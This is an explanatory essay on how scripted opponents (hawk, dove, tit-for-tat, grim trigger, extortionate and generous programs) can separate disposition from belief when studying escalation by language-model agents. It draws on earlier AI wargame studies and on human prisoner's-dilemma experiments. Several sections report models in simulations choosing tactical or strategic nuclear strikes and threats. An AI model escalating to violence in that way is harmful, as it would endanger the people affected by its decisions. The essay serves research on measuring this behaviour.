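# Scripted opponents in conflict games with language-model agents

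## Why experimenters replace one player with a program

A scripted opponent is a player whose moves come from a fixed rule written in code rather than from a person or an AI model. Researchers use scripted opponents to study language-model agents, which are language models that read a description of a situation, choose an action, see the consequences and choose again. They put the agent in a simulated dispute against a program that always attacks, never attacks or copies the agent's last move, then repeat the dispute with a different program. They count how often the agent escalates, which means choosing an action more hostile than restraint, such as defecting in an abstract game with a payoff table, or attacking or moving to a higher level of force in a simulated crisis. If the agent escalates more against one program than against another, its behaviour depends at least partly on its opponent.

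The best-known simulations of AI in conflict work differently. In them, models play models.

### When both sides are models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each game, eight copies of one language model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn an agent could take up to three actions from a menu ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could send any number of messages. A separate model summarised the consequences, which all the agents read the next day. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and the base version of GPT-4, which had no safety training. Each model played ten games from each of three openings, in which one nation had just invaded another, one had just launched a cyberattack, or nothing had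 happened yet.

To compare the runs, the researchers scored each action for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. When GPT-3.5 controlled the nations, the average daily score per nation rose from 10.15 to 26.02 even in the neutral opening. GPT-4 committed no violence in any of its ten runs from the same opening.

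One passage from these runs shows how hard such results are to interpret. Before ordering a full nuclear attack on Purple, the GPT-3.5 agent in charge of Red expressed both fear and ambition in one sentence, writing that Purple's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security and that the strike would establish Red's dominance in the region. Purple also ran on GPT-3.5, so the threat Red responded to came from another copy of the model under study.

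Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used stronger models and only two players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself (self-play). Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that they saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne placed the options on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (strategic nuclear war). Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike in 76 percent. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a built-in accident rule moved a lower choice up the scale.

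The 95 percent figure counts games, each with two players. Individually, Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent, and even these rates depend on each model's opponent. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat against major cities, while the game between Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went above 125. Since GPT-5.2 did not exceed 250 in any game of that scenario, the 575 must have come from Claude. One game per pairing is too few to show whether Claude would have gone higher against a more aggressive opponent, or stayed lower against a gentler one that did not lose ground.

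Each model's moves also influence its rival's. In the 268 cases where Payne could observe what followed a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever picked one of the eight options for making a concession, so the tournament provides no evidence of how a model would respond to one. In 86 percent of the games, accidents made moves harsher than intended, and the rival saw the harsher move without learning that it was unintended. A player that only retaliates could end up in a nuclear exchange this way.

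So a war at the end of such a game has several possible explanations. The model may have been aggressive from the start, it may have tried to strike first because it expected an attack, or it may have retaliated. These explanations are hardest to tell apart in self-play, because any change to the model also changes its opponent.

### The corpus or the objective

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats, commitment and resolve, while little has been written on ending a nuclear war or tolerating a defeat. Deterrence also requires governments to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they may be, and their private doubts seldom appear in training data. Panda and Reddie argue that a model trained on this literature has many patterns of escalatory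 reasoning to draw on and few of the other kind. They offer this as a plausible explanation and present no experiment. Rivera and colleagues had suggested much the same two years earlier and said it needed testing.

A corpus of this kind could well explain why the models reason so fluently about credibility and windows of opportunity, but it explains less well why they differ. All the large developers train on much of the same public text, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were near opposite ends of the range of violence in the 2024 simulations, and GPT-5.2 stayed below the nuclear threshold for 40 turns when it played a copy of itself. Payne suggests that a later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome. Its median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. He concedes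 that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure cannot be fully separated from that of the story.

Another possible cause of escalation is the game itself. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first set-up, the players chose their own aims, and the crisis passed with some nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again resolved the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. They infer that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets, and that earlier studies may have measured the game more than the models.

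Some of the conflict in these games may come from their rules and prompts. In Payne's simulation, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. In one scenario, he tells each leader that the rival may launch within hours and that failure to strike first means certain destruction. Rivera and colleagues gave their nations conflicting aims, which for some included overturning the existing order, and acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied agents without such conflicts. In the benchmark *Age of LLM*, two models play a strategy game under a prompt that ranks destroying the enemy base first and treats peace as only a draw. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes its lopsided outcomes as partly an artefact of the stated goal.

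Objectives cannot be the whole explanation either, because the peaks of 850, 575 and 125 in Payne's alliance scenario arose under the same rules and instructions. League and Dawson also acknowledge that they can prove little, since they had only a few runs of each set-up and their games differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Their players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs of one model version in one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. Those runs would settle a good deal, but they would not vary the opponent. Changing Red's objective also changed the kind of opponent Blue faced, and League and Dawson do not report which side used nuclear weapons first.

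### Disposition, belief and two theories of war

A model may escalate because of its disposition or its belief. Its disposition is its tendency to escalate regardless of what it has reason to expect from the opponent. Its belief is what it expects the opponent to do, whether it has inferred this from earlier moves or read it in the prompt. A model with a hostile disposition attacks a neighbour even when it expects peace, while a model with a fearful belief attacks a peaceful neighbour only because it mistakes that neighbour for an attacker.

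The corpus explanation could work through belief as easily as through disposition. A reader of Cold War strategy might learn to expect ruthless rivals without learning to be ruthless. Prompts also shape belief directly. Payne's briefing for one of the two states describes the rival leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk, before that rival has made a move. Payne also asked each model to forecast its opponent's next action, which is about as close as this kind of simulation comes to recording belief. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. Payne thinks Gemini's overestimates may account for some of its aggression, but the forecasts cannot confirm that because Gemini's rivals were reacting to Gemini throughout.

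A model's disposition is also hard to measure. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), answers that reflect a stable tendency should not change when a researcher rephrases the question, yet earlier experiments found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. Any claim about a model's disposition therefore describes how often it acts a certain way over many runs under a particular prompt. Changes over time are also ambiguous. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the median severity of chosen actions rose between the first and second rounds for nearly all the models and for the human participants. The study attributes this more to adaptation to events than to a fixed appetite for risk.

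Scholars of international politics have argued about the same ambiguity in human leaders for decades. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways misjudgement leads to war. In the spiral model, each state exaggerates the other's hostility. One arms to protect itself, the other takes this as proof of bad intentions and arms in turn, and they end up fighting over differences they could have settled. In the deterrence model, the hostility is real, and an aggressor attacks because it underestimates the other side's willingness to fight. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which trace both models to Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), in each model a state adopts a policy that causes war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side give in. The models imply opposite remedies, since firmness provokes more escalation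 and conciliation calms things down in the spiral model, while firmness restrains an aggressor and conciliation invites attack in the deterrence model.

Payne's tournament offers some evidence for both the spiral model and the deterrence model. Nuclear moves mostly drew counter-escalation, which looks like what Stephen Van Evera describes in *Three Types of Spirals*, where conflict behaviour by each side elicits more from the other. But GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and Payne argues that its rivals had learned to trust its restraint and escalated because of it. The deterrence model predicts this. To find out which explanation fits a particular language model, an experimenter would have to make its opponent firm in some games and yielding in others and keep everything else the same, but the experimenter can't rely on another language model to play either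 part consistently.

### Three games and the effect of repetition

Whether firmness should restrain a player also depends on what the player stands to gain and lose. Game theorists model this with games in which two players choose at the same time between restraint and escalation. Each player has four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for escalating while the other player shows restraint. R, the reward, is the payoff when both show restraint, and P, the punishment, is the payoff when both escalate. S, often called the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for showing restraint while the other player escalates. The ranking of the four payoffs defines the game, so the numbers in the table are only examples.

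| Game | Order of the payoffs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T = 5, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0 |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | R = 5, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, escalating gives a player a better result whatever the other does. A model that escalates there may be hostile, frightened or simply choosing the higher payoff. In Chicken and the assurance game, the better move depends on what the player expects the other to do. Mutual escalation is the worst outcome in Chicken, so a player has reason to escalate if the other will give way and to give way if the other will not. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is best for both, and a player has reason to escalate only if it expects the other to do so. Chicken loosely resembles the situation described by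 the deterrence model, and the assurance game loosely resembles the one described by the spiral model. Crisis simulations seldom include a payoff table, so a model has to work out from the story which of these games it is in. Payne compares his own simulation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but its top rung partly resembles Chicken, since two simultaneous strategic strikes end the game in mutual destruction.

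When the game is repeated, an attack can change how the partner plays later. If the partner in the table's prisoner's dilemma shows restraint until the first attack and never again, attacking gains two points once (5 instead of 3) and loses two points on every later move (1 instead of 3). Restraint therefore scores higher as long as the game is likely to go on for a while. This changes if the players know which move is last. Nobody can punish an attack on the final move, so attacking is the better choice there. Since both players will then attack on the final move whatever happened earlier, restraint on the move before it has no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

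Models appear to follow this logic, or at least to reach the outcome it predicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 repeated games among model agents, 80 for each version of the rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the games under the basic rules and in 42.5 percent when the agents could communicate. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, with all four models tested. But each agent also knew that the others had received the same announcement, so it could have attacked either because future consequences no longer deterred it or because it expected the others to attack.

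Repeated play also gives a model evidence beyond the prompt, which is all it has in a single encounter. Over ten or twenty moves it sees what the opponent does, and an experimenter can watch whether the model's behavior changes as that record grows. For this purpose, the opponent's moves have to come from something other than another model.

### Same scenario, same prompt, different script

A scripted opponent lets the experimenter change only the rule by which the other side plays, while keeping the model version, the description of the crisis, the stated goal, the permitted moves and the payoffs fixed. The simplest comparison uses a hawk, which escalates on every move, and a dove, which never escalates. Other scripts respond to the model's moves, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last move. A scripted rule does not become more aggressive when the experimenter tests a newer version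 of the model, and it does not drift during a long game. If the prompt is identical in every condition, what the model learns about its opponent during play comes from the moves.

Suppose that three models all fight constantly in self-play. The first is set on attacking, the second attacks because it fears an attack, and the third fights because an early accident set off retaliation that never stopped. All three would soon be fighting a hawk, so they would still look much alike, but they should behave differently against a dove. The first would keep attacking, the second would start out hostile but could relax as the dove kept making peaceful moves, and the third would have nothing to retaliate against.

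The same comparison is also relevant to the disagreement over causes if the experimenter varies the stated goal. If the model has acquired a hostile disposition from its training corpus, it should attack a dove even when the prompt sets no objective. If League and Dawson are right, the model should attack the dove often when the prompt tells it to settle the dispute on its own terms, and rarely without that instruction. If the model has learned from the corpus mainly to expect the worst of others, it should attack early, before the dove has shown that it is harmless.

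## What programmed opponents showed about human players

Psychologists were already comparing how people played against hawkish and dovish programmed opponents in the 1960s. The US Office of Naval Research paid for some of this work under a contract titled "Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries". The usual game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which researchers call restraint "cooperation" and escalation "defection".

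### Doves, hawks and tit-for-tat

*The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (Keiffer and Deutsch, 1967) reported an experiment under that contract with 192 people from Columbia University's Teachers College and the actors' union in New York. Participants used a switch to choose red or green. In the basic version of the game, two cooperators won 10 cents each and two defectors lost 10 cents each. If only one player defected, the defector won 20 cents and the cooperator lost 20. Everyone played four blocks of 30 moves, supposedly against a new person each time. In three of the blocks, the other player was a script that acted as a dove, a hawk or tit-for-tat.

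Keiffer and Deutsch planned to compare all the blocks, but meeting the hawk changed how people played in the next block, even though they thought they had a new partner. They therefore analysed only each person's first block. That left six people per script in each version of the game, so these averages from the basic version are rough.

| Script | Cooperative choices in the first five moves | In the last five moves | In all 30 moves |
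|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2.8 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.3 | 4.0 | 21.7 |
| Hawk | 2.2 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

People defected on 73 percent of their moves against the hawk, 43 percent against the dove and 28 percent against tit-for-tat. The dove never defected, but defecting against it paid 20 cents instead of 10, and the instructions told people to make as much money as they could. They also had little reason to change how they played against the dove, because it rewarded whichever move they started with. One person cooperated with it once in 30 moves and another cooperated every time.

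In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking a dove is not clear evidence of hostility, because greed would lead to the same attacks. In an assurance game, a player loses points by attacking a dove, so greed would not explain the attack.

The way Keiffer and Deutsch displayed the payoffs also changed the results. They showed some participants the same game as a list of what each choice did for each player. In one version, cooperating earned the chooser 10 cents and the other player nothing, while defecting earned the chooser 20 cents and cost the other player 30. In another, cooperating earned the chooser nothing and gave the other player 10 cents, while defecting earned the chooser 10 and cost the other player 20. In both versions, the effects of the two players' choices add up to the payoffs of the basic game. People cooperated with the dove on 26.2 of 30 moves in the first version but on only 5.7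 in the second. With tit-for-tat, they cooperated on 13.5 moves in the first version. Keiffer and Deutsch guessed that defecting looked too greedy in the version with the 30-cent loss, but they had no data to test this.

Keiffer and Deutsch also cite several studies in which individualistic or competitive players exploited a dove, or unconditional cooperator, including Shure, Meeker and Hansford's *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (1965). Reychler's *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution* (1979) later tested how far the circumstances of the game could limit this exploitation. Eight variables together accounted for more than half of the variation in how people behaved towards a pacifist. The pacifist was most effective at reducing violence and exploitation when the "human distance" between the players was small, so an attack on a dove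 reflects the situation as well as the attacker.

Oskamp (1971) reviewed the experiments of this period in *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. March (2019) summarises these studies in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reporting that people cooperated more with scripts that had a higher fixed rate of cooperation. But they cooperated much more with scripts that responded to their moves, such as tit-for-tat, than with fixed-rate scripts. They also cooperated more with these responsive scripts than with each other.

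### What competitive people believe

When both players are people, a player's disposition can shape the evidence for that player's beliefs about others. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperative people expect others to vary, while competitive people expect everyone to be competitive. They argued that competitive people produce the evidence for this belief themselves. By repeatedly defecting, they provoke cooperative partners into defecting too, so they meet hardly anyone who behaves differently. Cooperative people do not provoke peaceful partners, so they see both cooperation and competition.

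If Kelley and Stahelski are right, a hostile player can end up with the same beliefs as a frightened one. A dove gives the player evidence against those beliefs because it cooperates whatever the player does, but tit-for-tat repeats the player's last move. One of Keiffer and Deutsch's participants cooperated only once in 30 moves against tit-for-tat. That participant could have seen the script cooperate at most twice, on its opening move and after their one cooperative move, so it would have looked almost like a hawk.

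Keiffer and Deutsch also had people write down, before each outcome, what they expected the other player to do, which let them separate two kinds of defection. The exploitation ratio is the share of defections among moves where a person expected cooperation, and the defence ratio is the share among moves where the person expected defection. People expected the most cooperation from the dove and the least from the hawk, so they were learning from the moves. Yet in five of the six versions of the game, the exploitation ratio was highest against the dove. Fear of an immediate attack cannot explain those defections, because the people who made them expected the dove to cooperate.

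Few researchers at the time reported this kind of evidence. Gold (1968) complained in *Personality, Perceptions of the Adversary, and Plans to Cooperate* that without such evidence nobody could explain exactly why experiments on the same variable gave different results.

### Extortion and generosity

Later experimenters used scripts that were harder for players to figure out. For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each against one of four programs. The students did not know that they faced a program or how long the game would last. All four programs decided at random whether to cooperate, with odds that depended on the previous round. Against any of them, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating. Two programs were extortionate, meaning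 they took a larger share of the gains than their partner. The other two were generous and let the partner earn at least as much as they did.

The students cooperated on 34.2 percent of their moves against extortionate programs and 67.7 percent against generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 percent, which was not statistically significant, and a third of the students playing them did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. The extortionate programs still outscored their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

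Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment. Against the stronger of the two extortionate programs, a student who cooperated ten percent less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Withholding cooperation counts as costly punishment only if cooperating would have paid better, and the experimenter can't know that without knowing the other player's rule. An experiment with two human players could therefore hardly have shown this kind of punishment.

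The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the students tended to copy the program's last move. They cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after both sides had defected, so a player who always copied the program's last move would have stayed in mutual defection until the end. The same player would have cooperated throughout with a generous program, which opened with cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that such reciprocity can come from conformism or a wish for fairness. The low cooperation against extortion therefore doesn't show how much the students resented it.

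Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with the stronger program of each kind and 256 students. They told half of the students that the opponent was a computer, and ran games of 60 and 500 rounds. Students who knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds cooperated about as often with the extortionate program (68.4 percent) as with the generous one (64.5 percent), and the extortionate program earned 30 percent more than the generous one. In the other conditions, people cooperated more with the generous program. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to work out how a program with random moves behaves.

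### Playing a known computer

March surveyed 90 experiments with computer players, excluding those that deceived participants, and published the journal version in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*. He found that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally towards computers than towards other people. People often learn to exploit computer players, even some that adapt to their choices, although sophisticated algorithms can outperform people in certain settings.

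Some of the clearest evidence comes from public-goods games, in which each player can keep a sum of money or put some of it into a common pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. When experimenters replaced the other players with computers that repeated choices from an earlier session, contributions fell by about half. March takes this to mean that around half of the usual contributions come from confusion about the game, since players had little social reason to give anything to a computer.

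Confusion may not explain all the remaining generosity. ZME Science (2023) quotes a study in which people played with computers after being told that their contributions would not benefit anyone else. Half of the 72 players still gave more when the computer gave more, and only 21 percent always gave nothing. This looks like fairness, even though the players had no other person to treat fairly. In *Kindly Confused*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) found in two studies that "social" variables predicted who would cooperate with computers, and they question whether confusion and concern for others can be neatly separated.

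*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, which reviews the instructions of more than 160 studies, reports drastic differences in how researchers handled the computer's winnings and what they told participants about them. If nobody receives the winnings, concern for the other player's income gives a person no reason to cooperate. If the money goes back to the experimenter, a participant who is generous to the computer may be trying to benefit the experimenter.

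Telling participants that the other player is a man or a machine doesn't always affect how much they cooperate. It made no difference in Downing and Ritter's (1976) *Effects of Contingencies on Cooperative Responding in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, where the anticipated outcomes were electric shocks. Participants did cooperate more when the other player copied their previous move.

Information about the computer's rule can change behaviour too. In an experiment by Andreoni and Miller that March describes, people cooperated more when they knew they were more likely to meet a computer playing tit-for-tat. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with such a computer.

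### Motives that a model may not share

Hilbe's students may have given up money because they resented an unfair partner. A language model in the same game has no money to give up, since its payoffs are numbers in a prompt, and it may not feel resentment. It may still retaliate, either because it learned to from text about people who do or because it calculates that retaliation will pay off. But the difference between 34 and 68 percent cooperation among the students doesn't predict how models will behave. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has since tested models against the same kinds of programs.

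A person who is told that the other player is a computer may stop worrying about that player's earnings. Concern for earnings is also an uncertain explanation for a model's behavior, because usually neither side earns anything. A model that defects more after reading the word "computer" may be imitating how people treat machines, or it may expect a computer to play differently.

The dove's weakness in the prisoner's dilemma comes from the payoffs, so it applies to models as well. A model trying to maximize its score has the same reason to defect against a dove as a person who wants the money. But carry-over from one opponent to the next is easier to prevent with models. Keiffer and Deutsch could not make a participant forget the hawk, so they compared different people against different scripts. A researcher can start a model afresh for each script, with no earlier game in its prompt, and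 compare how the same model plays against all of them.

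## The standard scripts and the evidence each one gives

Most scripts for repeated matrix games need only the outcome of the previous round. Five numbers completely describe such a script: its probability of cooperating on the first move and its probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines many of the classic strategies this way.

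| Script | First move | After both cooperated | After only the script cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random opponent | p | p | p | p | p |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
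| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 |

Hilbe and colleagues wrote the programs in the last two rows for their experiment with students, and Jung and colleagues later used them with language models. The figure of 0.1 for generous tit-for-tat comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which ran tournaments between ten coded strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

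Researchers sometimes use the same name for different rules, so a reader needs the rule as well as the name to know what a model faced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the figure from the payoffs instead of setting it at 0.1, and gets one third when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. It also defines "tit for two tats" as cooperating unless the other side has defected twice in a row. Payne and Alloui-Cros use that name for a program that tests its opponent by opening with cooperation, defection and cooperation.

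### Moves that do not depend on the model

Restraint does not improve a hawk's behaviour, but the model only gets evidence of this if it tries restraint. If it attacks throughout, the hawk's attacks could be retaliation. Likewise, the model must attack a dove to get evidence that the dove never retaliates.

A random opponent cooperates with the same probability, p, on every move. It is a hawk when p is 0 and a dove when p is 1, so an experimenter can vary its hostility in small steps. This is useful in games where the better choice depends on what the other side is likely to do. With the example payoffs given earlier for the assurance game, restraint earns an average of 5p points per move and escalation earns 2p + 1, so restraint earns more when p exceeds one third. In Chicken the two formulas are swapped, so escalation earns more when p exceeds one third.

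The model needs many moves to estimate p. When p is one half, a random opponent has about an 89 percent chance of cooperating between three and seven times in ten moves. Two copies of a model could therefore face the same script, with one meeting a mostly friendly opponent and the other a mostly hostile one. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament between language models and classic strategies, in which every pairing was repeated with 20 random seeds to allow for chance in both the models' answers and the strategies. An experimenter can also draw the random moves in advance and use the same sequence for every model.

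In a fixed history, the experimenter writes the whole record before the model chooses. Jung and colleagues showed models a short list of a stranger's moves, such as four cooperations and one defection, and then asked for a single decision about the stranger. They also gave the stranger a public score that added a point for each cooperation and subtracted one for each defection. The model had taken no part in those moves, so it could not have provoked the defection.

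An experimenter can also write a history that includes the model's own moves, to study how a normally peaceful model behaves after a first attack that it did not choose but that the record attributes to it. The format of such a record may differ little from that of a live game. For example, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played each other and fixed scripts, with a prompt that listed both players' moves in all earlier rounds. An experiment that ends after one choice cannot show how the model would respond to what happened next, but replaying a recorded opponent over a whole game can.

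Some scripts change their rule midway, for instance from dove to hawk after the tenth move. If the experimenter sets the timing in advance, the model's moves cannot affect it. The model's moves after the change show how quickly it responds to new evidence. After ten cooperative moves and three defections, a model that relies on the overall record would still put the chance of cooperation at 77 percent, while one that relies on the last move would predict another defection. However, a model that attacked just before the change could reasonably mistake the new hostility for retaliation.

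### Moves that depend on the model

Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the model's previous move. It always cooperates with a model that always cooperates, and from the second move on it always defects against a model that always defects. The script is the same in both cases, so the second model's own moves caused the defection it faced. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which uses five fixed strategies, describes tit-for-tat and grim trigger as reactive for this reason.

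Tit-for-tat can turn a small difference between two models into a large difference in their results. Suppose that both models copy their opponent's last move, but one opens with cooperation and the other with defection. The first model and the script cooperate for the whole game. The second model and the script take turns defecting, so the model defects on half its moves. Against a hawk or a dove, both models would have faced the same moves and differed only in their opening.

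Suspicious tit-for-tat defects on the first move and then copies the model's previous move. The opening attack is unprovoked, because the model has not moved yet. If the model keeps cooperating, the script cooperates from the second move on. If the model instead copies the script's previous move each time, the two players take turns attacking. This script shows whether a model can leave a single unprovoked attack unanswered.

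Generous tit-for-tat can break a cycle of retaliation because it sometimes cooperates after the model has defected. In a short game, how often it does this matters a great deal. If it has a 10 percent chance of cooperating after each defection, the chance that it cooperates at least once after five defections is 41 percent. If the chance each time is one third, that figure is 87 percent. If the model never defects, this script plays exactly like ordinary tit-for-tat.

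Grim trigger cooperates until the model defects once, then defects for the rest of the game, as a hawk would, even if the model goes back to cooperating. A high rate of defection against grim trigger can therefore come from one early attack followed by many moves on which cooperating would only have lost points. The first defection is more informative than the total, because the script has not provoked the model before then.

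### What three peaceful moves can show

Suppose a model considers its opponent equally likely to be tit-for-tat or a random opponent with p at one half. The model has cooperated throughout, and the opponent has cooperated on three moves. Tit-for-tat was certain to produce these moves, while the random opponent had a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce the evidence, then divides by the total for all the explanations:

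P(tit-for-tat) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 8/9

The probability that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat would have been 2/3 after one cooperative move and 4/5 after two. If the opponent defected on the fourth move, the probability would fall to zero, because tit-for-tat never defects just after the model has cooperated. The calculation also depends on the model's own moves. If the model had defected from the start, the same three cooperative moves would have ruled out tit-for-tat, which would have defected on the second move.

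Now suppose that the opponent could also be a dove or grim trigger, and that all four scripts are equally likely at the start. After the same three moves, the probability of the random opponent is 1/25 and that of each other script is 8/25. More peaceful moves would make the random opponent even less likely, but they could never separate the dove, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which behave identically until the model escalates. In the following example, the model defects on its fourth move and then returns to cooperation (C stands for cooperation and D for defection).

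| Player | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Dove | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The opponent's fifth move distinguishes the dove from the other two scripts, and its sixth distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model earns 8 points on moves four and five against a dove and 5 against either of the others, compared with 6 if it had kept cooperating. The model therefore loses one point by testing tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, it loses that point and also the chance of cooperation for the rest of the game.

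One of the coded players used by Payne and Alloui-Cros estimates the probabilities that its opponent is tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a dove or a hawk. It updates these after every move and chooses the best response to the most likely type. While it keeps cooperating, it cannot tell tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a dove apart, because all three cooperate in return.

If a model never attacks, an experimenter can't use its games to compare how it responds to a dove, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because all three opponents behave identically. Any difference in what the model writes about them must come from chance, unless the prompt described them differently.

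### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets a determinant to zero. An extortionate strategy with a factor of 3 exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by three times as much as its opponent does.

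The strong extortion program in the first table has a factor of 3, and its four probabilities are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. Against a model that always cooperates, the program cooperates on 7 of every 11 moves in the long run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program averages 3.73 points and the model averages 1.91. Compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, the program gains 2.73 points, three times the model's gain of 0.91.

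The model would have trouble recognising this program from its moves. The program looks much like a random opponent with p at 0.64 if the model always cooperates, and exactly like a hawk if the model always defects, so the model has to vary its own moves to discover that the program responds to them. As Hilbe and colleagues point out, a single selfish move does not make an opponent extortionate, and the pattern only emerges over the course of a game.

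Different rules can also impose the same relation between the scores. Press and Dyson's example, with probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, also has a factor of 3. After it cooperates and the model defects, this version cooperates half the time, while the program in the table never does. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024), the standard definition of extortion requires complete knowledge of a strategy's probabilities, which a player in the game does not have. The paper proposes a method of detecting extortion.

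A player might refuse to cooperate with an extortioner, hoping to force a fairer split. Press and Dyson note that this is futile if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Unless the model knows that its opponent is a script, it can't rule out that refusing might work.

Generous zero-determinant strategies have the opposite effect. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) defines them as strategies under which either both players receive the payoff for mutual cooperation or the generous player receives less than its opponent. The strong generosity program always cooperates with a model that always cooperates, so it is one of the scripts that look identical until the model escalates. If the model always defects, the program still cooperates on about 31 percent of moves. The model then averages 2.23 points and the program 0.69, but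 the model would average 3 by always cooperating.

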